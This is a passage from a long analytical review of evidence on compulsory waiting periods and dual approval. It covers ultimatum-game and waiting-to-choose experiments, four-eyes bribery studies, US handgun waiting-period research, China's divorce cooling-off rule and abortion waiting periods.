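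Suppose a chamber has three equal factions and must choose between budgets A, B and C. One faction ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two factions prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every budget would lose to one of the others, and the outcome depends on who arranges the votes. A second chamber with a different mix of members can block the choice of whichever majority happened to form. But when the choices lie on a single line and the middle members of both chambers want about the same thing, both chambers will support a move towards the middle, and the second chamber will add little delay.

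The defence depends on the chambers having similar middle members. If the middle members sit at 0.3 and 0.7, each chamber has a stable majority, but the two chambers cannot agree to change any policy between those points. Critics of extra vetoes object more broadly that vetoes protect the status quo whether it is good or bad. Vetoes block harmful laws, but they also block useful ones and the repeal of old mistakes. If two reviewers each pass 80% of good proposals, together they will stop 36% of good repeals.

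Adding a veto also does not filter out rash decisions in particular. Suppose the players at 0.3 and 0.7 face a surveillance policy of 0.5, which neither can change. After a terrorist attack, panic temporarily raises their ideals by 0.3, to 0.6 and 1. They can now agree on anything between 0.5 and 0.7, and they pass a law at 0.65. When the panic fades, the player at 0.3 wants to undo the law, but the player at 0.7 refuses. A single decision maker with an ideal of 0.3 would also have overreacted, but could have reversed the law afterwards.

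The veto would have worked if the player at 0.7 alone had panicked, because the other would have refused to raise surveillance. Shared panic weakens a veto just as correlated errors weaken a second check. A rule requiring both players to vote again after the panic had passed would have stopped the law, because the player at 0.3 would then have preferred to stay at 0.5.

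## Experiments on waiting and on second approval

If anger fades, people who answer an insulting offer a day later should reject it less often than people who answer at once, but experiments have had mixed results. Requiring two officials to agree should stop some bribes if they judge separately. Experiments suggest that this can fail because officials who share a decision also talk to each other and share the gains.

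### Answering an unfair offer later

Researchers often study anger and delay with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. People often turn down low offers even though this costs them money.

Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, paired 168 students at Maastricht University to split €10. In half of the pairs, the responder answered on seeing the offer and then filled in a questionnaire. In the other half, the questionnaire came first, which delayed the answer by about ten minutes. Acceptance of €1 offers was 0% without the delay and 66% with it, and acceptance of €2 offers was 16% without it and 75% with it. Each percentage is based on few people, because each group had only 42 responders, who received offers of various sizes.

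The students who waited may not have chosen better. Proposers knew about the delay in advance, and those who faced one tended to offer less. The most profitable offer for a proposer would have been €5 without the delay and only €1 with it. People who are likely to reject an insulting offer on the spot have some protection against getting one, and a rule that makes them calm down first may weaken that protection.

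Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, had the same people decide twice, so their results can show individuals changing their minds. Grimm and Mengel's cannot, because they compared different people. In the 2008 study, an online experiment with 1,250 participants, proposers could split ten units equally or keep eight and offer two. Responders gave an answer and only then learned that they could reconsider it 24 hours later. Some participants played for cash at €1 a unit. Others played for lottery tickets, each with a 1-in-500 chance of winning €500, to imitate high stakes cheaply. The table shows how people responded to the offer of two units.

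| Response to the unequal offer | Cash (94 people) | Lottery tickets (112 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected it at first | 40 (43%) | 31 (28%) |
| Rejected it a day later | 37 (39%) | 23 (21%) |
| Switched from rejecting to accepting | 9 | 11 |
| Switched from accepting to rejecting | 6 | 3 |

Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when the stakes seem high, but the evidence is thin. The fall in the lottery group has a p-value of 0.029 in a one-sided test but about 0.057 in a two-sided test. The difference between the groups depends on a net change of eight people in one and three in the other.

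Of the 206 people who received the unequal offer, 177 kept their first answer, including the roughly 7% who never came back to reconsider. Nine switched from accepting to rejecting, so the extra day seems to have made some people less willing to accept.

Fading anger may not explain the switches to acceptance either. A day later, people who got the unequal offer still reported more anger than people who got the equal one. Nine of the 11 lottery players who switched to accepting said, in effect, that two tickets were better than none. They may have been just as annoyed as before but paying more attention to the prize.

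Grimm and Mengel's students waited before giving any answer, as a legal waiting period requires, while Oechssler's participants answered first and could then withdraw, as a cooling-off right allows. The effect was much larger in Grimm and Mengel's experiment, perhaps because people are reluctant to reverse an answer they have already given, a possibility that Oechssler and colleagues raise. But the experiments also differed in the size of the offers, the setting and the length of the delay, so the comparison is only suggestive.

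In *The effects of time delay in reciprocity games*, Neo, Yu and colleagues (2013) also found that people rejected fewer offers in the ultimatum game after a delay. They found no effect in an investment game, in which the second player decides how to repay the first player's trust. In a follow-up study, people who waited reported more satisfaction and less disappointment, yet more satisfied people were more likely to reject the offer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that delay works simply by improving people's mood.

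### Knowing the choice before the wait

A wait might also help people who are calm, although the beta-delta model predicts no benefit if they decide only at the end of the wait. *Waiting to Choose* (Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, 2016) tested this on 122 online workers, who earned $20 for a session of about three hours.

Workers counted the zeros in large tables, which took about a minute per table. They could do 40 tables in the first of two work periods, or put some or all off until the second. Putting work off usually meant doing more of it. At the steepest rate, someone who postponed all 40 tables had to do 60. Finishing the tables early didn't shorten the session, so nobody could gain by rushing. The researchers randomly assigned workers to four groups.

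| Group | Learned the options | Chose | Started the first work period | Average tables in that period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | At the start | At the start | At once | 30.4 |
| Informed wait | At the start | After an hour | After an hour | 35.4 |
| Advance choice | At the start | At the start | After an hour | 31.6 |
| Uninformed wait | After an hour | After an hour | After an hour | 29.1 |

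Workers who knew their options and then waited an hour took on five more tables in the first period than those who chose at once, an increase of 17%. Workers who waited an hour without knowing their options did no better than those who hadn't waited. The delay seems to have helped only when people could use it to think about their options, though with about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect of waiting alone.

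Present bias does not explain the pattern well. If it were the main cause, choosing an hour ahead should have helped at least as much as waiting, but it helped significantly less. Imas and colleagues favour an explanation based on a model by Gabaix and Laibson, in which people picture later consequences only vaguely and give them too little weight, but see them more clearly after thinking about them. This adds a third reason for a wait to those from Loewenstein's and Laibson's theories, and it applies even when the person is not angry or tempted.

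Because the online workers might have asked someone for advice during the hour, Imas and colleagues repeated two of the conditions with 72 people in a laboratory, where they banned phones and conversation. The informed wait again increased early work, by 14%. Afterwards everyone answered trick questions they had not seen before, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Both groups got about two out of three right on the standard version. The wait improved the decision people knew about without making them more careful in general.

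The team ran its third study in a grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They gave 258 customers a coupon for one bag of flour that gained another bag for each day they kept it, up to five. Of the customers who could redeem it at once, 25% settled for one bag, compared with 9% of those who had to wait a day before the same schedule began.

The shop study is weaker evidence than the other two. Customers without a wait were already in the shop, so cashing the coupon right away saved them a return trip, while the others had to come back anyway. The wait also may not have increased the total amount of flour collected. Among customers who held out past the first opportunity, those in the waiting group redeemed their coupons 0.73 days sooner, mostly for four bags. If these waiting-group customers averaged four bags, the overall averages would be about 3.7 bags with the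 wait and 3.8 without it. Imas and colleagues point out that those who resisted immediate flour were probably more patient to begin with, which explains why they held out longer but doesn't raise the waiting group's average.

Other experiments fit the idea that advance knowledge helps. In *Temptation over time* (2020), DeJarnette offered participants a banana or chocolate and told some of them beforehand that the choice was coming. Those people were 28% more likely than the others to take the banana. In *When waiting to choose increases patience* (2013), Dai and Fishbach found that people who had learned of a decision a month ahead made more patient choices. But as Imas and colleagues note, a month also gives people time to talk to others or get used to waiting. Some choices may not respond to reflection at all. Imas and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Andersen and others in which extra time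 made no difference to how people shared money or whether they cheated.

Brownback, Imas and Kuhn (2020), in *Behavioral Food Subsidies*, tested the effect of advance notice on real shopping. They recruited low-income shoppers across the United States through a phone app and offered most of them 30% off fruit and vegetables. Some learned of the discount in the shop, and others 4 to 48 hours earlier. Many could choose a discount on baked goods instead. In data from 805 shoppers, the wait added $1.46 per trip to spending on fruit and vegetables. That is 28% of what the discount added, but about 16% of what shoppers with a discount and no wait spent in total. Most of the sample (83%) had said they wanted to eat more fruit and vegetables, so the extra spending was at least consistent with their goals.

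The result is less certain for shoppers who had no choice of discount, for whom the estimated effect was $1.14 and could easily have been chance (p = 0.34). To keep the discount, shoppers who had to wait also had to complete a task on their phones within a set window, with one chance to make up for a missed task. Among shoppers without a choice of discount, those with this task completed 2.56 trips on average, compared with 3.04 for the others. They spent more per trip ($12.20 compared with $11.23), but their recorded spending over the whole study was lower, at about $31 per shopper compared with $34. They may have bought more on trips they didn't report. Still, data on completed trips alone would leave out the people whom the procedure had put off.

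Grimm and Mengel used three different questionnaires to fill the wait and found no significant difference between them in how often students accepted offers. One asked neutral questions, such as the student's favourite colour, another contained puzzles like those in an intelligence test, and the third asked about social justice. All of the students had already seen the offer, so they could think about it whichever questionnaire they were given.

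Across these experiments, knowing the decision in advance seems to matter more than the passage of time or having particular material to think about. A legislature that wants deliberation should therefore start the waiting period only after people know the terms. If a lender reveals the interest rate only after a three-day wait, customers can't use the wait to compare it with other rates.

### Pausing before taking advice from AI

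People who use AI advice face a similar problem, because they may accept a wrong suggestion without examining it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an online experiment in which 199 people made decisions about food with help from a simulated AI. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to wait for the suggestion, ask for it, or decide for themselves before seeing it.

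Together, the three obstacles reduced the number of wrong suggestions people accepted but did not eliminate the problem. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the protection less. The combined result cannot show that a delay alone would be enough, because one of the obstacles, making one's own decision first, takes work as well as time.

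Designers have proposed many other pauses. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) groups waiting periods with other ways to improve self-control, and separates them from prompts that interrupt habitual behaviour. One of its examples is the notice beneath ChatGPT's input box that encourages users to check information. A permanent notice neither delays users nor requires them to act, so the experiments on waiting give little reason to expect it to help much. A tool that asked users to write down their own answer before showing the AI's would be closer to what Buçinca and colleagues tested.

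### Two people and one bribe

Anti-corruption advisers often recommend the four-eyes principle, which requires two officials to approve a decision. If half of all officials would take a certain bribe and the two decide separately, only a quarter of pairs would grant a corrupt favour. A briber who has to pay both officials also needs twice the money.

Schickora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found that corrupt behaviour in a bribery game rose rather than fell when two people had to make the official's decision together. The pairs could exchange messages, which Schickora analysed. Arguments about profit dominated the discussions and crowded out concern for the people corruption would hurt.

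Sharing the blame could produce such a result even if neither person persuades the other. For example, an official who would gain €6 from a bribe but pay €8 to avoid the guilt would refuse it when acting alone. If a second official must also approve, and each receives €6 but feels only half as guilty, the bribe is worth a net €2 to each, and both accept. This happens only if sharing reduces each person's guilt by more than it reduces each person's bribe.

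Collusion can also grow because dishonesty helps a partner. In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had one person roll a die in private and report the number to a partner, who then rolled and reported too. If the two reports matched, each player received that number of euros. Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time, but the pairs reported matches about 82% of the time. People who rolled and reported both numbers alone claimed a match about 55% of the time. Pairs lied less when the payments did not benefit both players equally.

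This game is closer to an office where two employees earn a bonus only if their figures agree than to a bank where one employee reviews another's payment, because the partner was not assigned to check the first player's report. It still suggests that a second approver should not earn a commission on the transactions they approve.

Separate pay may not be enough to keep an approver honest. Kocher, Schudy and Spantig (2018), in *I Lie? We Lie! Why?*, compared people who reported a die roll alone with people who first chatted in a small group. Group members lied more, whether or not they benefited from each other's lies. In their chats they made more arguments for lying than for honesty, which also changed their views about how far the norm of honesty applied. An approver with no money at stake could pick up the same views from colleagues.

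Sah and Stiglitz's calculation applies only if approvers decide independently, and these experiments gave people reasons and opportunities not to. Institutions can try to restore independence by assigning the second approver at random and keeping the two from discussing the case before they decide. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (Abbink, 2004) gives some evidence for random assignment. It found that bribery fell when officials did not keep dealing with the same briber, but it rotated single officials and did not test a second approver.

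The bribery and dice experiments also leave out much of what makes a second approver useful. An employee who proposes a theft to a colleague risks being reported and fired, while two strangers who lie about dice risk very little. The experiments also don't test whether the second person catches honest mistakes, such as a wrong account number. A bank could therefore find that dual approval prevents many errors and some fraud even though it increases collusion among a few pairs.

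### Small stakes and willing participants

People in these studies usually had a few euros, an hour of dull work or a bag of groceries at stake. Larger stakes might make people think harder without a compulsory wait, so the wait would have less effect. Larger stakes might also produce stronger emotions that take longer to fade. Oechssler's lottery doesn't settle this, because two tickets had an expected value of only €2.

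The waits in most of the experiments lasted between ten minutes and two days. Some legal waiting periods are about that long, but the results are weak evidence about a six-month wait for a divorce. Imas and colleagues say that they cannot tell how long a wait has to be to work, or whether it stops working when people face it repeatedly. In the grocery experiment, the pattern of higher spending in the groups with more interventions was clearest on the first two of four trips. This could mean that the effect wears off, which would be a particular concern when an employee sees the same prompt fifty times a day.

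Participants also chose to take part. About 90% of Oechssler's participants were university students, and all had signed up to hear about economic experiments. Such volunteers may take an invitation to reconsider more seriously than someone who wants to finish a purchase and sees the delay as an insult. A volunteer who dislikes waiting can also easily drop out of a study, while a buyer who faces a legal waiting period must wait, give up the purchase or find a way around the rule. The researchers rarely followed participants long enough to learn whether they were glad of their final choices.

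## Gun purchase waiting periods as natural experiments

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, found that 44 US states (counting the District of Columbia) required handgun buyers to wait at some point between 1970 and 2014, typically for two to seven days. States adopted and repealed these rules in different years, and death certificates record suicides and homicides in every state, so researchers have studied gun waiting periods more than any other kind of waiting period.

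Many of the laws began as a way to give officials time to investigate the buyer, not as cooling-off periods. Murphy, Rowen and Wynosky (2026) trace this history in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, written on behalf of gun owners and shops who oppose Maine's waiting period. California introduced a one-day wait for this purpose in 1923, and New Jersey a seven-day wait in 1927. For the same reason, the federal Brady Act imposed a nationwide wait of up to five business days for handguns in February 1994. An instant background check replaced that wait in November 1998, and at least 14 states have since dropped their own. Thirteen states and the District of Columbia still have waiting periods, ranging from three days in Florida to 30 in Minnesota.

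The Brady Act is especially useful to researchers because it imposed a new wait on 19 states whose legislators had not chosen one. A state that passes its own law may be reacting to a rise in deaths, or its residents may already be changing their behaviour.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

A simple comparison of states with and without waiting periods would be misleading, because states with strict gun laws also tend to have fewer guns. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* reports that the 2020 gun suicide rate was 1.8 per 100,000 people in Massachusetts and 20.9 in Wyoming, but differences in gun ownership could explain much of that gap.

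Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in states that adopt a waiting period with the change in states that don't. Suppose a state adopts one and its gun suicide rate falls from 10 to 9 per 100,000, while the average rate in states without one rises from 8 to 8.5. That state's rate changed by −1 and the average elsewhere by +0.5, so the estimated effect is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 per 100,000. This calculation removes the effects of lasting differences between the states, such as gun ownership, and of anything that affects all states equally.

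The estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, which researchers call the parallel trends assumption. They cannot test it directly, but they can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts before the law. In the example, suppose the adopting state's rate had already fallen from 11 to 10 in the previous period, while the others' had risen from 7.5 to 8. The gap would have narrowed by 1.5 before the law existed, so the law may have had no effect.

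One remedy is to fit a separate straight-line trend for each state and check whether deaths departed from it after the law. In the example, this reduces the estimate to zero. But if a law's effect builds up gradually, the trend line can absorb some of it, so an estimate that disappears under this test is doubtful but not necessarily wrong.

### Homicides and suicides

Luca and colleagues applied the method to every change in state handgun waits since 1970, then separately to the Brady years. The table shows their estimates, adjusted for background checks, income, age and other differences. The percentages are converted from their published coefficients, and an asterisk marks results with a p-value below 0.05.

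| Change in deaths | Main estimate, 1977–2014 | Brady years, 1990–1998 | With state trends, 1977–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun homicides | −17%* | −17%* | −12%* |
| Other homicides | −3% | −7% | −3% |
| Gun suicides | −7%* | −6%* | −1% |
| Other suicides | −1% | +2% | +5% |
| All suicides | −2%* | −4% | +2% |

The fall in gun homicides appears in all three columns. Other homicides did not change significantly, which suggests that killers did not switch to other weapons and makes it less likely that the states that adopted waiting periods were simply becoming less violent.

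The Brady result is less secure than the matching 17% makes it look. All 19 states that got a new wait got background checks at the same time, so the analysis depends heavily on the eight other states that got the checks without a new wait to separate the effects of the two policies. When Luca and colleagues left out the adjustments for background checks and other factors, the estimated fall in gun homicides during the Brady years was about 10% and could easily have been chance. In the longer data, gun homicides were already about 4% lower two years before adoption and 7% lower one year before. Neither figure is statistically significant, but a fall that starts before the law may have causes other than the waiting period.

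The results also depend on how researchers classify states. Luca and colleagues classified 16 states differently from Ludwig and Cook's 2000 study of the Brady Act, partly because some already had waiting periods. They credit these corrections with making the effect on homicide clear. They also count permit systems that delay a purchase as waiting periods, which other researchers do not always do.

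The main estimates show gun suicides falling by 7% to 11%, depending on the adjustments. With state trends and the full adjustments, the fall shrinks to about 1%, and a rise in non-gun suicides more than offsets it.

Edwards, Nesson, Robinson and Vars reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2018. They found that mandatory delays in handgun purchases reduced gun suicides by 2% to 5% but had no consistent effect on homicides (Medical Xpress, 2018). The two teams studied many of the same laws and deaths but disagree about which kind of death waiting periods prevent. With only about 50 states to compare, reasonable choices about classification and adjustment can change the answer.

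### Counties near a state border

County data offer another test, because a waiting period should have less effect where people can easily buy a gun in a nearby state with no wait. *Do Gun-Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?* (Arnold and Priestley, 2025) used county deaths from 1991 to 2019 and found that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by about 5% and all suicides by about 2%. Counties within 50 miles of a state with no wait had no statistically significant fall, and counties further away accounted for the overall result.

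The two percentages are consistent. Guns account for roughly half of US suicides, so a 5% fall in gun suicides would reduce the total by about 2.5% if nobody switched to another method. A statewide change such as better mental health care would not easily explain the border pattern, because it should help border counties too. But death counts cannot show whether anyone crossed a border to buy a gun, and border counties may differ in other ways. Healthcare Economist (2025) reports the study's rough estimate that 870 fewer people would have died by gun suicide in 2019 if the remaining states had adopted waiting periods.

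If buyers cross state borders to avoid waiting periods, a national waiting period could have a larger effect than the average for existing state laws. The effect in a small state acting alone may be smaller than that average.

### A larger estimate that does not add up

Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026) report a much larger effect in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* They compare county deaths from 1959 to 2019 in ten states that adopted a waiting period and 13 that never did. They use data from places and years without a waiting period to predict the rate each adopting county would have had without one, then subtract that prediction from the actual rate. This avoids a problem with older difference-in-differences methods, which can compare later adopters with early adopters where the law may still be changing deaths.

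In one study, waiting periods reduced gun suicides by an estimated 0.92 per 100,000 people, or 12%. But the study's results for particular groups are hard to reconcile with that figure.

| Group | Estimated fall per 100,000 | Fall as reported in percent | Group's average rate in the whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.92 | 12% | 8.45 |
| Men | 1.5 | 11% | 14.86 |
| White people | 14.4 | 37% | 16.11 |
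| People aged 55 and over | 25 | 40% | 24.99 |

The estimated fall of 1.5 among men is plausible, since men are about half the population and the overall rate would fall by about 0.75. The estimated fall of 14.4 among white people is too large to be plausible. If three-quarters of residents were white, it would lower the overall rate by 10.8, which is more than the average rate itself. If other people's rates stayed the same, white people would have to make up only about 6% of the population for the overall rate to fall by 0.92. Among older people, the estimated fall is as large as the group's average rate, and with a p-value of 0.18 it could be chance.

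Hadah and colleagues urge caution about the size of the subgroup results, which small counties may explain. In a county with 100 older residents, one suicide produces a rate of 1,000 per 100,000, and the study's average gives that county as much weight as a large city. Rates among older people vary widely, with a standard deviation of 221 around an average of 25.

They also estimate that each extra day of waiting reduces gun suicides in the whole population by 0.063 per 100,000, or 0.74%, but this result is not statistically significant at the 5% level. For people aged 55 and over, the estimated reduction is 5.63 per 100,000 for each day. At that rate, a wait of less than five days would eliminate gun suicide in this group, yet several states require ten or more. The evidence that longer waits save more lives is therefore weak.

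The results for repeal raise a different doubt. In eight states that repealed their waiting periods, gun suicides rose by 4.5% and suicides by other methods rose by 12.6%. The rise in gun suicides is consistent with waiting periods having a protective effect, but repeal should have little influence on suicides by other methods, so something else was probably raising suicides in these states. If it affected both kinds equally, gun suicides would have risen by 12.6% without repeal, and repeal would appear to have lowered them.

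Hadah and Compta (2021) revised their paper in August 2025. In an earlier version, the overall fall was only 0.47 per 100,000 and gun suicides also fell slightly after repeal, but neither change was statistically significant. That version used a different estimation method and a slightly different set of counties. Because the results changed this much between versions, the 12% figure is much less certain than its precision implies.

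The claim that waiting periods prevent about 3,000 deaths a year could hold only if every American lived under one. The figure matches 0.92 deaths per 100,000 people multiplied by the entire US population of about 330 million.

### Separating waits from other gun laws

States often pass several gun laws together, so in a simple comparison the effect of the whole package looks like the effect of the waiting period. Hadah and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Luca and colleagues added handgun permits and concealed-carry laws to their analysis, and their main results barely changed.

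Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, examined several common gun policies using deaths in all states from 1979 to 2019. The estimated effects of individual policies were often small and uncertain, but the most restrictive set of policies was associated with 20% fewer gun deaths than the most permissive. This pattern would be expected if several laws each help a little, because small effects are easier to detect in combination. The study gives legislatures some reason to expect a package of restrictive laws to save lives, but it does little to show how much a waiting period contributes.

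The research organisation RAND (2026) published the fifth edition of its review of gun policy research in January, covering 207 studies. RAND excludes simple comparisons of states at one point in time, according to a report by The Trace (2020) on an earlier edition. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that the review found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides, and limited evidence that they reduce total suicides and gun homicides. Moderate is below RAND's highest rating, "supportive", which it gives to laws requiring safe storage of guns around children.

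These ratings describe the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. The evidence is stronger for all homicides than for gun homicides, which is odd because a waiting period should work by preventing killings with guns. The review covers studies published through 2024, so it does not include Arnold and Priestley's border result or the 12% estimate.

### How a wait could prevent a death

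Luca and colleagues suggest three ways a waiting period could prevent gun deaths. An emotion such as anger or despair may fade before the buyer gets the gun. The opportunity for violence may pass, for example because the intended victim has left town. Or someone with a temporary motive may never start the purchase, knowing they cannot have the gun at once.

How long the benefit lasts depends on whether the buyer still collects the gun. A buyer who calms down but collects it anyway has it at home during the next crisis, while a wait that leads someone to give up the purchase may prevent a death years later. A wait can save lives in all three ways, but only the first explanation requires a change of mind.

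The length of the wait could help distinguish these explanations. Hadah and colleagues estimate a fall of 0.063 per day of waiting and 0.92 overall. At that daily rate, the overall fall would require almost 15 days, which is longer than most waits. If both estimates are right, much of the benefit comes from having any delay at all. That could be because some buyers want a gun immediately or not at all, or because other laws took effect along with the waiting period. The estimates are too imprecise to tell which.

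Every explanation has more difficulty accounting for people who already own a gun, because they do not need to buy another one in a crisis. Hadah and colleagues find especially large falls among white people, who are more likely to own guns, and suggest that the wait may delay access to an additional weapon. This is unconvincing, because owners can still use the gun they have.

If a waiting period works only by delaying guns that people would use within days, a 5% fall in gun suicides means that at least one in 20 involves a gun bought days earlier. A 12% fall would mean at least about one in eight, and the 17% fall in gun homicides that Luca and colleagues estimated would mean at least about one in six. Part of each fall could instead come from people who never buy the gun and so can't use it later. Researchers can't tell from county and state death totals whether the people who died had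 bought a gun that week, that year or long before, but they could use records of individual buyers to measure how much each effect contributes. The LongSHOT project has tracked handgun ownership among about 28.8 million adults in California.

A waiting period prevents fewer suicides if people switch to other methods, but it can still prevent some. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* puts the death rate at about 90% for attempts with a gun and 53% for hanging. Suppose a waiting period keeps 100 people from attempting suicide with a gun, about 90 of whom would have died. If all 100 attempted hanging instead, about 53 would die, and if only half did, about 27 would. A waiting period could therefore save lives even if everyone still made an attempt. If it does, total suicides should fall, but the evidence on this conflicts. Arnold and Priestley find a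 2% fall, while Luca and colleagues estimate a 2% rise when they account for state trends, though that rise could be due to chance.

### The cost to people in danger

A delay can also harm someone who needs a gun for protection. Murphy and colleagues describe a woman in Maine who tried to buy one because a stalker was harassing her. She passed the background check instantly but had to wait until the following Tuesday because the shop was closed on Sunday and Monday. They argue that victims of domestic violence are at greatest risk just after leaving an abuser. Maine has no exception for such buyers, but Minnesota lets law enforcement waive the wait for someone facing a threat.

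These accounts come from people suing to overturn the law, and they do not show how often such cases occur. Homicide figures include people killed by an attacker while waiting for a gun, so a fall in homicides already accounts for those deaths. The figures do not cover non-fatal attacks or the fear of people who have to wait. Napoletano lists defensive gun use among the large gaps in RAND's evidence.

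### The constitutional dispute

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether cooling-off periods violate the Second Amendment. In 2025 the Tenth Circuit ruled against New Mexico's seven-day wait. It held that the wait burdens the right to keep and bear arms, has no adequate precedent in the country's history of gun regulation, and rests on the assumption that citizens cannot be trusted with their own rights. Murphy and colleagues argue that the decision also implicitly invalidates the three-day wait in Colorado, which is in the same circuit.

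In April 2026 the First Circuit found Maine's 72-hour wait likely constitutional and lifted an order blocking it. The judges reasoned that the Second Amendment protects having and carrying guns, and that a law about acquiring them is presumptively lawful unless the state uses it abusively. They did not ask whether similar laws had existed before. Maine's challengers petitioned the Supreme Court on 25 August 2026 to resolve the conflict. By then, Florida's attorney general had offered to concede that the state's three-day wait is unconstitutional, and another appeals court had heard arguments about Vermont's waiting period.

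Better estimates of lives saved may have little effect on whether courts uphold waiting periods. In 2022 the Supreme Court rejected weighing a gun law's benefits against its burdens and told courts to look to historical tradition instead. If judges strike down some waiting periods, researchers will have another set of changes to study that state legislators did not choose, like those the Brady Act imposed in 1994.

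## Waiting periods for divorce, abortion and consumer contracts

Someone who asks for a divorce or an abortion may have already decided after weeks of thought. A compulsory wait will then probably change few minds, but it can still affect the outcome if it requires a second trip. Consumer law often uses a cooling-off period instead, which lets buyers cancel a contract after signing it.

### Divorce in China

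Since 1 January 2021, Chinese couples who agree to divorce have had to wait 30 days after applying to a civil affairs office. Either spouse can withdraw the application during that time. The couple must then return within another 30 days to collect the certificate. *Divorce Rate Halves After China Brings In Cooling-Off Period* (Lin, 2021) reports that the application lapses if they do not appear in person. The rule therefore adds a second appointment as well as a wait, and either spouse can block the divorce at either stage. It does not apply to divorces that courts grant.

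Sixth Tone's *Keeping Cool Over China’s New Divorce ‘Cool-Off Period’* (2021) reports that supporters of the rule wanted to reduce impulsive divorces, protect children and stabilise families. It argues that people who need a divorce will get one anyway, after a longer period of distress. When the state broadcaster asked social media users about the rule, the vast majority of more than 600,000 responses opposed it, though people who feel strongly are the most likely to answer such a poll.

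China registered 296,000 divorces in the first quarter of 2021, 72% fewer than in the previous quarter, according to Sixth Tone's *‘Cool-Off Period’ Greatly Lowered Divorce Rate, China Says* (2021). Many couples had rushed to divorce in December to avoid the cooling-off rule, which raised the earlier figure and lowered the later one. The fall from the first quarter of 2019 was 71%. This comparison avoids the inflated figure for late 2020, but the early 2021 total is still missing the couples who hurried in December. That total also covers only about two months of new divorces, because couples who applied in January could not finish until the end of the month. Lin's figure for the first half of the year implies about 670,000 divorces in the second quarter, more than twice as many as in the first.

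*The Impact of Divorce Cooling-Off Period on Registered Divorces* (Zheng, Niu and Chen, 2024) estimates that the cooling-off period reduced registered divorces by 2.6 million a year. That is hard to believe, since the entire fall from the 2019 peak to the 2022 low was 1.95 million. The paper's national equation fits seven coefficients to seven years of data, so it could fit any seven numbers exactly and cannot show how much of the result is due to chance. Using pooled data from 31 provinces, the paper estimates a fall of 43,530 per province, or about 1.35 million in total.

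China registered an average of about 3.85 million divorces a year from 2017 to 2019 and 2.28 million a year from 2021 to 2023. This 41% fall is similar to the provincial estimate. But the rule took effect during the pandemic and everywhere at once, so researchers have no provinces without it for comparison.

Some couples may have gone to court instead. The table combines the registered figures with total divorces. The 2019 and 2021 totals are calculated from divorce rates reported by Zheng and colleagues, and the 2024 figures come from Cheng (2025), in *China records 6.1m marriage registrations in 2024*, and Yicai Global (2025).

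| Year | Registered divorces | Court divorces | All divorces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.05 million | about 0.7 million | about 4.7 million |
| 2021 | 2.14 million | about 0.7 million | about 2.8 million |
| 2024 | 2.62 million | about 0.9 million | about 3.5 million |

Registered divorces fell by 1.4 million between 2019 and 2024, while court divorces rose by only about 0.2 million, so most of the fall was not due to couples divorcing in court instead.

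Registered divorces have risen every year since 2022 and reached 2.743 million in 2025, according to CGTN's *2025* (2026). They were still about a third below the 2019 level. In the first half of 2026 they were 4% higher than a year earlier, according to Global Times' *China registers 3.275 million marriages in H1, down 264,000 year-on-year* (2026). Yicai Global's *New Marriages in China Sink to 18-Year Low in First Nine Months* gives a total of 2.08 million for January to September. The rise may include couples whom the rule only delayed, but it may also reflect the end of the pandemic. Annual marriages have roughly halved since 2013, which leaves fewer recently married couples who could divorce, so the rule is unlikely to explain the whole fall since 2019.

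South Korea introduced a cooling-off period before China did. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Lee, which found that divorces fell but applications did not change significantly. This suggests that couples were not discouraged from applying, but some dropped out afterwards. A 2015 study by Wie and Kim found a lasting fall of about 9% in completed divorces. If the Chinese rule had a similar effect, it would account for less than a quarter of the 41% fall, though the two countries' rules and circumstances differ.

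A couple may drop out because they have reconciled, one of them missed an appointment, or one refuses to let the other leave. A violent spouse can withdraw the application or skip the second appointment, and the victim then has to start again or go to court. Critics warned of this both before and after the rule took effect. The official totals do not separate divorces that an abuser blocked from those that a reconciled couple abandoned.

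### Abortion in the United States

Supporters of waiting periods for abortion say that women need time and information before an irreversible decision. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Supreme Court allowed states to regulate abortion unless they imposed an "undue burden", a test it abandoned in 2022. The Court upheld Pennsylvania's 24-hour wait, partly because it would help ensure a well-considered decision, and considered the wait a minor imposition. Opponents reply that women have usually decided by the time they contact a clinic. A federal judge who blocked Tennessee's 48-hour wait in 2020 called the idea that women must calm down first "highly insulting and paternalistic". *Tennessee's Mandatory Waiting Period for Abortion*, from the Center for Reproductive Rights, reports that the judge also found that the wait severely burdened most women seeking an abortion.

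Myers (2021), in *Cooling off or Burdened?*, compares two versions of abortion waiting-period laws. By 2018, 15 states let women receive the required counselling remotely, so they needed only one trip to the clinic. Another 11 states required counselling in person, which meant two trips. Most states in both groups set the wait at 24 hours. If the laws' effects came from giving women time to think, the two versions should have had similar effects.

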